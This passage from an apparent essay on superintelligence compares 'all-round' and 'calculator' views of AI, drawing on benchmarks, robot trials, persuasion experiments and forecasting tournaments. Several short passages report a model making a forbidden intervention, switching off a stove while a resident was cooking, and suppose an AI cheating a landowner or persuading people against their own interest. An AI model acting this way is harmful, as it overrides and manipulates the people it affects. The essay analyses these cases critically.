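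Alexander also reminds Pinker of his forecasting record. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't correctly answer how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered them easily. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. Pinker could still be right that intelligence is not a single quantity. But anyone who holds that view needs another way to predict what the next model will be able to do, and Alexander's crude extrapolation worked better than Pinker's doubts.

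Alexander then argues that a single scale is more real than Pinker allows. He points to studies which found that mental abilities are correlated in rats, in primates and across species, as they are in people. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on any given benchmark (a standard set of test questions), from grammar to software engineering. Models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting elections, often without special training in either.

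This is impressive, but there is reason for caution. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, models of very different size and date will show a strong common factor if developers have been improving many things at once, even if translation and forecasting have little to do with each other. This may not matter for Alexander's forecast. If every skill has improved with each generation, it is reasonable to expect further improvement, whatever the cause.

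The other reason matters more for the two pictures of superintelligence. The common factor comes from comparing AI systems with each other, not with people. Suppose that between two generations a model's score at mathematics rises from 10 to 1,000 and its score at bargaining from 1 to 5, while a good human scores 100 at mathematics and 50 at bargaining. A statistician would find one factor because the two skills improved together, but the newer model would still be far worse than the human at bargaining, despite being far better at mathematics.

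Alexander considers this unevenness, which he calls "spikiness". He accepts that current systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the systems' weakest skills. That follows only if every skill keeps improving until it passes the human level. He is right that nobody has shown that progress will stop short of that level, but it is also unproven that systems will pass it at every task.

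In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. By then, other people were following his dispute with Alexander. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir" and responds to Alexander's talk of machines smarter than humans by asking, "Smarter at what?"

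### Better at every task, with no scale

One possible answer to Robbins is that "better at everything" means better at each task on the list. No scale is needed under this definition, because nobody has to decide how much bargaining is worth compared with mathematics.

In the worked case, suppose the machine's third score rises from 0.1 to 0.7, above the human's 0.6, so that the machine now leads in all three environments. Its weighted total is then 0.7625 with the original weights and 0.6875 with the first and third weights swapped, while the human's is 0.525 either way. Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that every choice of weights is arbitrary, the machine would have the higher total under any positive weights, because it scores higher in every environment.

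A simple way to imagine such a machine is that it does everything a human mind can do, but faster. Bostrom calls this a speed superintelligence. If a machine could do all the thinking of a good construction manager in a thousandth of the time, we could say it was the better planner without a theory of intelligence.

Alexander makes the point with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017), which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake may be very long but only a few inches high. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that a word can be clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in close ones.

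The joke works because a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person. A snake is longer than a person but much thinner, so the joke doesn't settle whether it is larger. The machine that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is like the snake. Real machines will resemble cruise ships if the all-round picture is right, and snakes if the calculator picture is right. The parody is therefore a good argument against Kelly's view that "smarter than humans" can't mean anything, but not against the view that the phrase is meaningful and machines may never fit it.

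Even a very capable machine would struggle to be better than humans at "every task" if tasks are divided finely enough. A woman will probably remain better than any machine at recalling what her grandmother's kitchen smelled like. This is another reason careful definitions use the phrase "virtually all" tasks. It also means the number of tasks at which a machine falls short matters less than which tasks they are and whether anything else depends on them.

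### The profile of systems in late 2026

AI systems in late 2026 are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander cites as a kind of IQ for machines. Epoch scored GPT-4, released in 2023, at 125.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. An average like this can't show where a system is weak.

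Mathematics is now among AI's strongest subjects. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best score in July 2025 had been about 5 per cent. Genewein and colleagues list other recent feats, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

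ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which humans can solve. Astra's score depended heavily on the software that ran alongside it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The best systems had scored around half of one per cent in March. On longer work, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can now complete research tasks that take four to eight hours, but that people had to step in during more than half of the successful ones.

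These scores give Alexander some support, since a striking weakness shrank a great deal within six months. They also show why reports need to state which tools a system had. If capability means what a system can do with suitable tools, the higher ARC-AGI-3 score is the better measure of Astra's capability, although the lower one is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. But all these tests have answers that a computer can mark or an engineer can check quickly. Nobody has an answer key for a conversation with a landowner, so we know most about the parts of the profile that are easiest to measure, which may also be the easiest to train.

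How much a weak spot matters depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose that the scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 are the machine's chances of success at designing the factory, financing it and buying the land, and that the project fails if any of these steps fails. The chances then have to be multiplied:

machine: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

human: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

The machine has the better average but is less than half as likely as the human to get the factory. If the human takes over the purchase, their joint chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, which is higher than either's chance alone.

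### People who use AI as the rival

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that an AI working alone should be compared with people who are using AI, and claims that no AI is more intelligent than those people. People have always extended their abilities with tools, the paper argues, so it makes little sense to compare the newest tool with people working without any.

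The factory calculation shows that the claim is plausible as long as machines have weak spots. There is also a more general argument for it. People who have an AI can always adopt its answer, so it seems they can't do worse than the AI would, and they will do better whenever they have a better answer.

This general argument proves too much, because it would apply equally well to an AI of any ability. A child who copies every move from a chess program plays as well as the program, but the program is still better at chess than the child. Whether a machine has overtaken people depends on what the people add to what the machine can do alone.

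Sometimes adding a human makes the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where the humans had been better than the AI and to hurt where the AI had been better, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. The same would happen with the factory if the machine's chance of buying the land rose to 0.7. The machine would then have a 0.567 chance of completing the project by itself, and a human who insisted on handling the purchase would lower that to 0.486.

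Genewein and colleagues see another difficulty in comparing AI with people who can use AI. Every improvement in AI also improves what those people can do, so the standard rises as fast as the machines improve. The researchers' imaginary experts have the tools of 2010, which keeps the standard fixed, so one year's machines can pass it even if the previous year's did not.

For judging danger, though, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better standard. A machine that tried to cheat the landowner in 2030 would face someone who could ask her own AI to read the contract. It might outperform any team of experts from 2010 and still fail to cheat her. But her AI would have to detect the trick and tell her about it, so the claim depends on people's AI systems being good enough and doing what they are asked.

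The human share of such teams may also become very small. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better hardware, more spending and more efficient programs, has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would in principle provide enough to run 10 billion copies of an AI for each copy running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The researchers also expect any thinking tasks that still need a human to become bottlenecks, and pressure to automate them to grow. A person nominally in charge of a million programs could read only a few of their reports.

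### Tasks that only a person can do

Even the most capable machine couldn't do some tasks, because they require a human by law or by their nature. Under present rules, a computer can't serve on a jury, however well it weighs evidence. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but it can't win the women's 100 metres. And a machine wouldn't become a boy's mother even if it bandaged his knee and helped him with his homework better than she does.

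Researchers who ask about machines that can do everything usually exclude advantages that come simply from being human. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of such machines by 2047.

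The exclusion is sensible, because the law, not a lack of ability, keeps a computer off a jury. But it covers only part of a juror's task. Following the evidence and persuading eleven other jurors are skills, and a machine could be better or worse at them than a human.

Respondents were also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, with the same exclusion. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116, almost seventy years later than for tasks. If an occupation were just a set of tasks, the two dates should be about the same. Perhaps the respondents answered carelessly, or perhaps they felt that a job such as nursing involves more than its listed duties.

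The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people are wrong to accept the list at all. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to calling a machine superhuman because it outperforms people at tasks of economic value. She argues that people can only call it that if they have already reduced a human being to a bundle of tasks and left out much of what makes a human life worth living, such as caring about others and feeling responsible for what one does. She worries that people who get used to this description will start to value themselves and each other by their output.

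Her objection is a good reason to drop "everything" from the claim that machines will be better at everything, since friendship is not a contest that a more efficient friend could win. But it doesn't show that machines will be less capable, because a machine could win a contract, an election or a war against people without caring about the result.

Roles that only people may fill can still limit a machine's power. Many of these roles, such as judge, voter, company director and mayor, carry authority over other people. In the factory example, only elected councillors can vote on the permit. A machine could write the application and answer every objection, but a majority of the councillors would still have to approve it.

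## Bodily skill and knowledge that is not in books

A machine can't legally vote on the factory's permit, but it could legally lay the bricks if it had the skill. Building the factory takes people who can feel when mortar is too wet or ease a three-tonne press through a doorway, and many of them could not explain how they do it. Some philosophers think that nobody can acquire such skill without a body and a life among other people. If they are right, a superintelligence that exists only as a program would lack this skill however well it reasoned, and in this respect it would be only a calculator.

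### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* contrasts knowing that Ithaca is in New York State with knowing how to play the piano, make a pie or walk. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued against the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers some truth about how to do it. Considering a truth is itself an act that people can do well or badly. On this view, to do it intelligently they would first have to consider another truth, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle therefore held that knowing how is "logically prior" to knowing that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*).

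Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples was the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each wobble. Roughly, the bicycle has to follow a curve of this size:

radius of the curve = speed² ÷ (g × tangent of the angle of lean)

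Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is 25 ÷ (9.8 × 0.087), or about 29 metres. Doubling the speed at the same lean makes the radius four times as large. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not help them ride, because nobody can do the calculation fast enough to stay upright. But a computer could do it thousands of times a second, so the formula can be part of a machine's skill.

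Philosophers still disagree about how different the two sorts of knowledge are. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) traces the current debate to a 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, a woman who knows how to swim knows that a certain way of moving is a way for her to swim. Neither their view nor Ryle's rules out skilled machines, and engineers can try to meet the requirements of both. Stanley and Williamson would require a machine to hold certain facts in a form it could act on, while Ryle would look for good performance in varied conditions and the ability to correct mistakes.

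Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used know-how to argue against the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books. A learner driver may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear. Dreyfus thought an experienced driver follows no rule and responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road. He called this skilful coping. He argued that programmers could not capture it by adding rules for the exceptions, because they would need still more rules to tell which exceptions matter in a given situation. He thought people avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as important.

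An observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec seems to support Dreyfus. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec noted that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he attributed the difference to evolution, since movement has been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning.

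Together, these ideas form an argument that a superintelligence would only calculate. According to this argument, practical skill depends on know-how that people can't fully put into words, and a computer can use only what someone has put into words. People get their know-how from having a body and living among others, but a computer has no body and doesn't live among others. So a system that calculates can't have practical skill. Ryle and Polanyi give good reasons to think that people can't fully state their know-how, but the claims about computers and bodies are more doubtful. Moravec's paradox doesn't add much support for them, because it shows only that some skills are hard to build into machines. Moravec expected robots to catch up with people as computers became more powerful.

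### Skills without written rules

The programs that Dreyfus criticised in 1972 ran on facts and rules that programmers had written by hand. Most of the robots discussed below are instead controlled by neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as the movement of a joint. During training, software measures how good the outputs are and changes the weights to improve them. Nobody writes a rule for catching a ball, and an engineer who looked through the millions of weights afterwards would not find one. The network's makers can't state the skill it has learned, much as Polanyi's cyclist can't state her own.

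A network does follow rules when it multiplies and adds as its program requires, but they are rules of arithmetic, not instructions for catching a ball. Similarly, a tennis player's nerve cells obey the laws of chemistry, but that doesn't mean the player is consulting rules about how to hit the ball.

One part of Dreyfus's argument survives. In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. A network learns from examples, but the examples don't settle which new situations are similar in the ways that matter. A network without human needs, a body or an upbringing might treat the wrong situations as similar. Researchers can test this by moving a system to a place it has never seen.

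*HomeLoop* (2026) tested AI models in simulated houses, where a model directs a robot and connected household devices. Gemma, a model from Google, passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. In one task, it made the kind of mistake Dreyfus had in mind: it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. It did this in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried the task, although it had made no forbidden interventions in the main house. Most people would know from experience not to do this. But the mistake shows only that Gemma generalised badly, because a simple scripted program completed the same tasks in the same homes without any human experience.

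### Table tennis, laundry and housework

Table tennis is a demanding test of bodily skill because players have only a fraction of a second to judge the ball's spin and reach it. In April 2025 Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, beat elite players but could not outplay professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace played best-of-three matches under official rules against eight people with current or recent professional rankings, and won at least one match against seven of them.

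| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | no |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | no |

Ace did much better against the women than against the men. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. It also couldn't produce as much spin as the professionals. They were all facing Ace for the first time, and Hirano said she had no idea what it was thinking, so opponents may do better once they are used to it. Even so, its play shows that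 a machine can be good at more than calculation.

Folding clothes is slower but requires dexterity, because cloth changes shape when touched. Sunday, a Californian robotics company, reported in July 2026 that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry with 99.1 per cent success in places it had never been. The clothes ranged from baby garments to 8XL shirts, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The figure is the company's own and covers only one chore. Sunday is also teaching Memo to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but says Memo can't yet do any of these reliably.

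Housework in a stranger's home requires a wider mix of skills. In September 2026 Figure, another Californian company, published a test of its humanoid robots in 30 homes around San Francisco. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure had trained them on these chores but not in the test homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

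That is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar bedroom, but too unreliable for housework. If each chore had a 56 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a robot would complete all three in only about 18 per cent of homes. These are Figure's own results, and independent experts had not reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Even in a familiar home, many robots have trouble with a job that takes them from room to room. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday, said that the models that run these robots often have little working memory. A robot carrying a plate from the table has to remember where the dishwasher is when its cameras can't see it.

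Some simulated robots do much worse. *CAPEX* (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra could carry out tasks in a simulated kitchen. On three of the 18 tasks, with 20 attempts at each, Astra placed a mug under a coffee machine 3 times, moved an object from a counter to a cabinet twice, and never moved one from a drawer to a counter. The same model solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so Moravec's observation still applied to one of the most capable systems of 2026. With a method that lets the model adapt its reasoning to experience, its successes on the three tasks rose to 6, 12 and 13. Astra could therefore do better than its original scores, but even 13 out of 20 is far below what a person could manage in a real kitchen.

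A robot's skills can also be very uneven within one room. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports an official re-evaluation of a system in simulated kitchens, where it succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6 per cent. The system moved objects from the sink to the counter 97 per cent of the time, but it turned off the stove only 13 per cent of the time and failed every attempt to fetch the toast.

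### Whose body has to do the learning?

Ace, Memo and Figure's humanoids all have bodies, so their successes don't refute the claim that practical skill requires one. That claim could mean that a system must learn through its own body, as a child does, or only that someone or something with a body must have the experience, and that the system can then learn from a record of it. The view that a superintelligence would only calculate requires the first, stronger claim. If the weaker one is true, a program could acquire practical skill before it had a body, and use the skill as soon as someone connected it to a robot.

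In an essay quoted by Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote that human minds depend closely on human bodies. He said the brain has built-in expectations of hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head, and that without them a baby could not begin to control its body. He also pointed to children who grew up without human company and never became able to use language. These are good reasons to think that a human mind needs a body and a culture, but weaker reasons to think that a machine does, because engineers can give a machine experience that a child has to gain for itself.

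Simulation can provide some of this experience. Sony AI trained Ace to rally mostly by trial and error in a simulated game, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, before the company moved it to real robots. Simulations still depend on the physical world. Sony AI used data from real matches to correct its models of how a ball flies and bounces, and says that Ace has to meet stronger and stronger players to learn how they play. The engineers also fitted more powerful motors and took more than 4 kilograms off the robot. Ace therefore needed improvements to both hardware and software, although Yudkowsky and Soares claim, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does.

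Robots can also learn from records of people. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces solely from first-person video filmed by people. The test in 30 homes gives better evidence because it included a comparison. Figure's model, which was first trained on a large collection of data about human behaviour, succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. A version without that first stage, but with the same training on the chores, succeeded in 9 per cent. If the company's figures are right, most of the robots' success in this test depended on the data about human behaviour.

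Robots can also learn from other robots' experience. In a 2025 test, the robotics company Physical Intelligence found that its robots followed instructions 86 per cent of the time in situations similar to their training. The rate fell to 74 per cent when the company trained them without data from other types of robot, and to 66 per cent when it left out data that stationary robots had collected in many homes. Leaving out captioned pictures and other web material made no difference in this test, which suggests that reading and looking at pictures are a poor substitute for records of movement.

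Physical Intelligence presents a newer model in *π0.7* (2026). The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot using this model folded T-shirts with 80 per cent success, although nobody had collected any folding data on that robot. The company says this matches the success rate of experienced human operators controlling the robot remotely for the first time.

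So the stronger claim looks false for at least some skills. The weaker one still stands, because in all these cases the skill came partly from contact with the physical world, whether by people, by other robots or by the engineers who measured how a ball bounces. Robots can also pass on tacit knowledge more easily than people can. An apprentice bricklayer may need years beside a master, but once one robot has learned to lay bricks, engineers can copy its weights to every robot of the same design, even though the engineers can't say what it has learned.

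### Teaching hands-on skill through text

An AI without a robot might instead tell people what to do. Its success would then depend partly on how much hands-on skill it could pass on in words. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The novices had eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks without human guidance. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

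The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the sequence, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the low numbers, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled people's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

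Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Polanyi's view, since a video can show what written instructions leave out. But the trial also gives a reason not to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Researchers had expected one task to be hard without a mentor, yet with a screen and unlimited attempts, 55 per cent of the internet group and 69 per cent of the AI group completed it.

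*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Clumsy hands were therefore not the only obstacle. Some of the novices failed because the AI lacked ordinary factual knowledge, the kind of knowledge a calculator should have. Rodriguez and colleagues think that trials with more advanced models could find a larger benefit, but by November 2026 nobody appeared to have published one.

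The trial also provides little evidence about how well an AI could direct skilled workers. The factory's contractors would already know how to lay bricks, so the AI would only have to tell them where to put the walls.

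## Persuading, forecasting and managing

Running a building project involves more than telling contractors where to put the walls. Someone also has to persuade the landowner to sell, predict how the council will vote, and keep the money from running out. The view that a superintelligence would only calculate implies that it would be bad at all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will pull far ahead of people at such tasks, but because they think people are already about as good at some of them as it is possible to be.

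### A prediction that could turn out wrong

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that both tasks have a high irreducible error, because chance plays a large part in the outcome, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They say chess is different because people are too slow at it, and a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves.

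Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much the prediction should allow for minor human weaknesses. In forecasting, the weakness is poor calibration. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In persuasion, the weakness is limited patience, and Narayanan and Kapoor might not count it as a meaningful win if an AI won only because it never got tired of arguing.

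The condition about self-interest matters more. In some earlier experiments, an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway, so such tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 typed conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in these participants' ratings with the change among people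 who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were well prepared. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

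| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, even the most persuasive individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

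The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the different groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each group was.

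This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a champion debater, as one would expect if both were near the limit of what a few short messages can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, and here it accounted for the AI's entire advantage. They could reply that a fair comparison would give the human simple tools, such as a file of prepared paragraphs to paste in. Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down.

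The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of them had talked to a persuader. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points.

### Is a donation against your interest?

In the fourth experiment, researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that made no appeal. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants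 another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

A donor acts against her own interest in the narrow sense that she ends up with less money, but if she cares about children and is glad she gave, the persuader has helped her do something she wanted to do. The donation was also only a pound. I therefore wouldn't count this experiment as a test of the prediction about self-interest, and before anyone ran it, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why they wouldn't either.

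But the result counts against their reason for the prediction. An AI could not have tripled the effect of professional fundraisers if the fundraisers were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

A better test would involve a choice that leaves the person substantially worse off and that she would reject if she understood it, such as selling her land for half its value. Researchers can't ethically do that to people, but they could use a game with real prizes in which the persuader argues for the worse option. One study suggests that an AI might do well in such a game. Its participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

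The experiments also leave out much of ordinary persuasion. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, and each persuader worked alone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that people trust friends and doctors more than strangers. A landowner who has known the local estate agent for twenty years may not be persuaded by a machine that makes 37 factual claims.

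### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting is easier to test, because forecasts can be compared with what happens. The AI systems that do it best are usually general models with extra software that guides their research. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked one of these systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. Nobody can check that forecast for years, so tournaments use questions whose answers will be known within months.

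Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap had already nearly closed. In a tournament on events between January and May 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. It combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and then scored the teams against each other. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80 per cent and the bots 78 per cent, the bots' score would be:

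100 × ln(0.78 ÷ 0.80) = −2.5

That was about the bots' average on the 63 yes-or-no questions. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, their average on such questions was −14.8, as if they had given 69 per cent where the professionals gave 80. The bots did worse on multiple-choice questions, averaging −5.0, and better than the professionals on numerical ones, averaging +3.5, but there were only 9 multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones. Over all the questions, their average was −1.25, up from −20.03 in 2025. The 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might be the better one.

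The bots came close to the human team only when they worked as a team. When Metaculus scored the bots and the ten professionals individually, nine of the professionals ranked above every bot. This individual ranking is less reliable than the team comparison because luck can easily change the order.

In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

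The human entrants competed as individuals, and they were not necessarily the best in the world. Many entrants to these contests answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but ranked below the middle when compared with the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Betting profits are even harder to interpret. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear less about the bots that lost money.

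Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions. The forecaster used to think that lacking the tacit knowledge people get from living would hold AI back. He now thinks that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. Preseen's system can do more of that analysis, and for one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

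So far, AI has matched good human forecasters on questions about the next few months without clearly surpassing them. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though the questions ranged from elections to cryptocurrencies and only some were about geopolitics. It doesn't yet show that they are right about the limit, because a machine that is improving quickly will match people at some point whether or not there is a limit at that level. If the bots' scores now stop rising, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor, and if the bots go on to beat the professionals by a wide margin, that will refute them.

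A manager also needs conditional forecasts, which these contests don't test, such as whether the landowner will sell if she raises her offer, and how much difference the higher offer would make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted expected AI to improve gradually and thought it was still worse than the best human forecasters.

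### Running a shop

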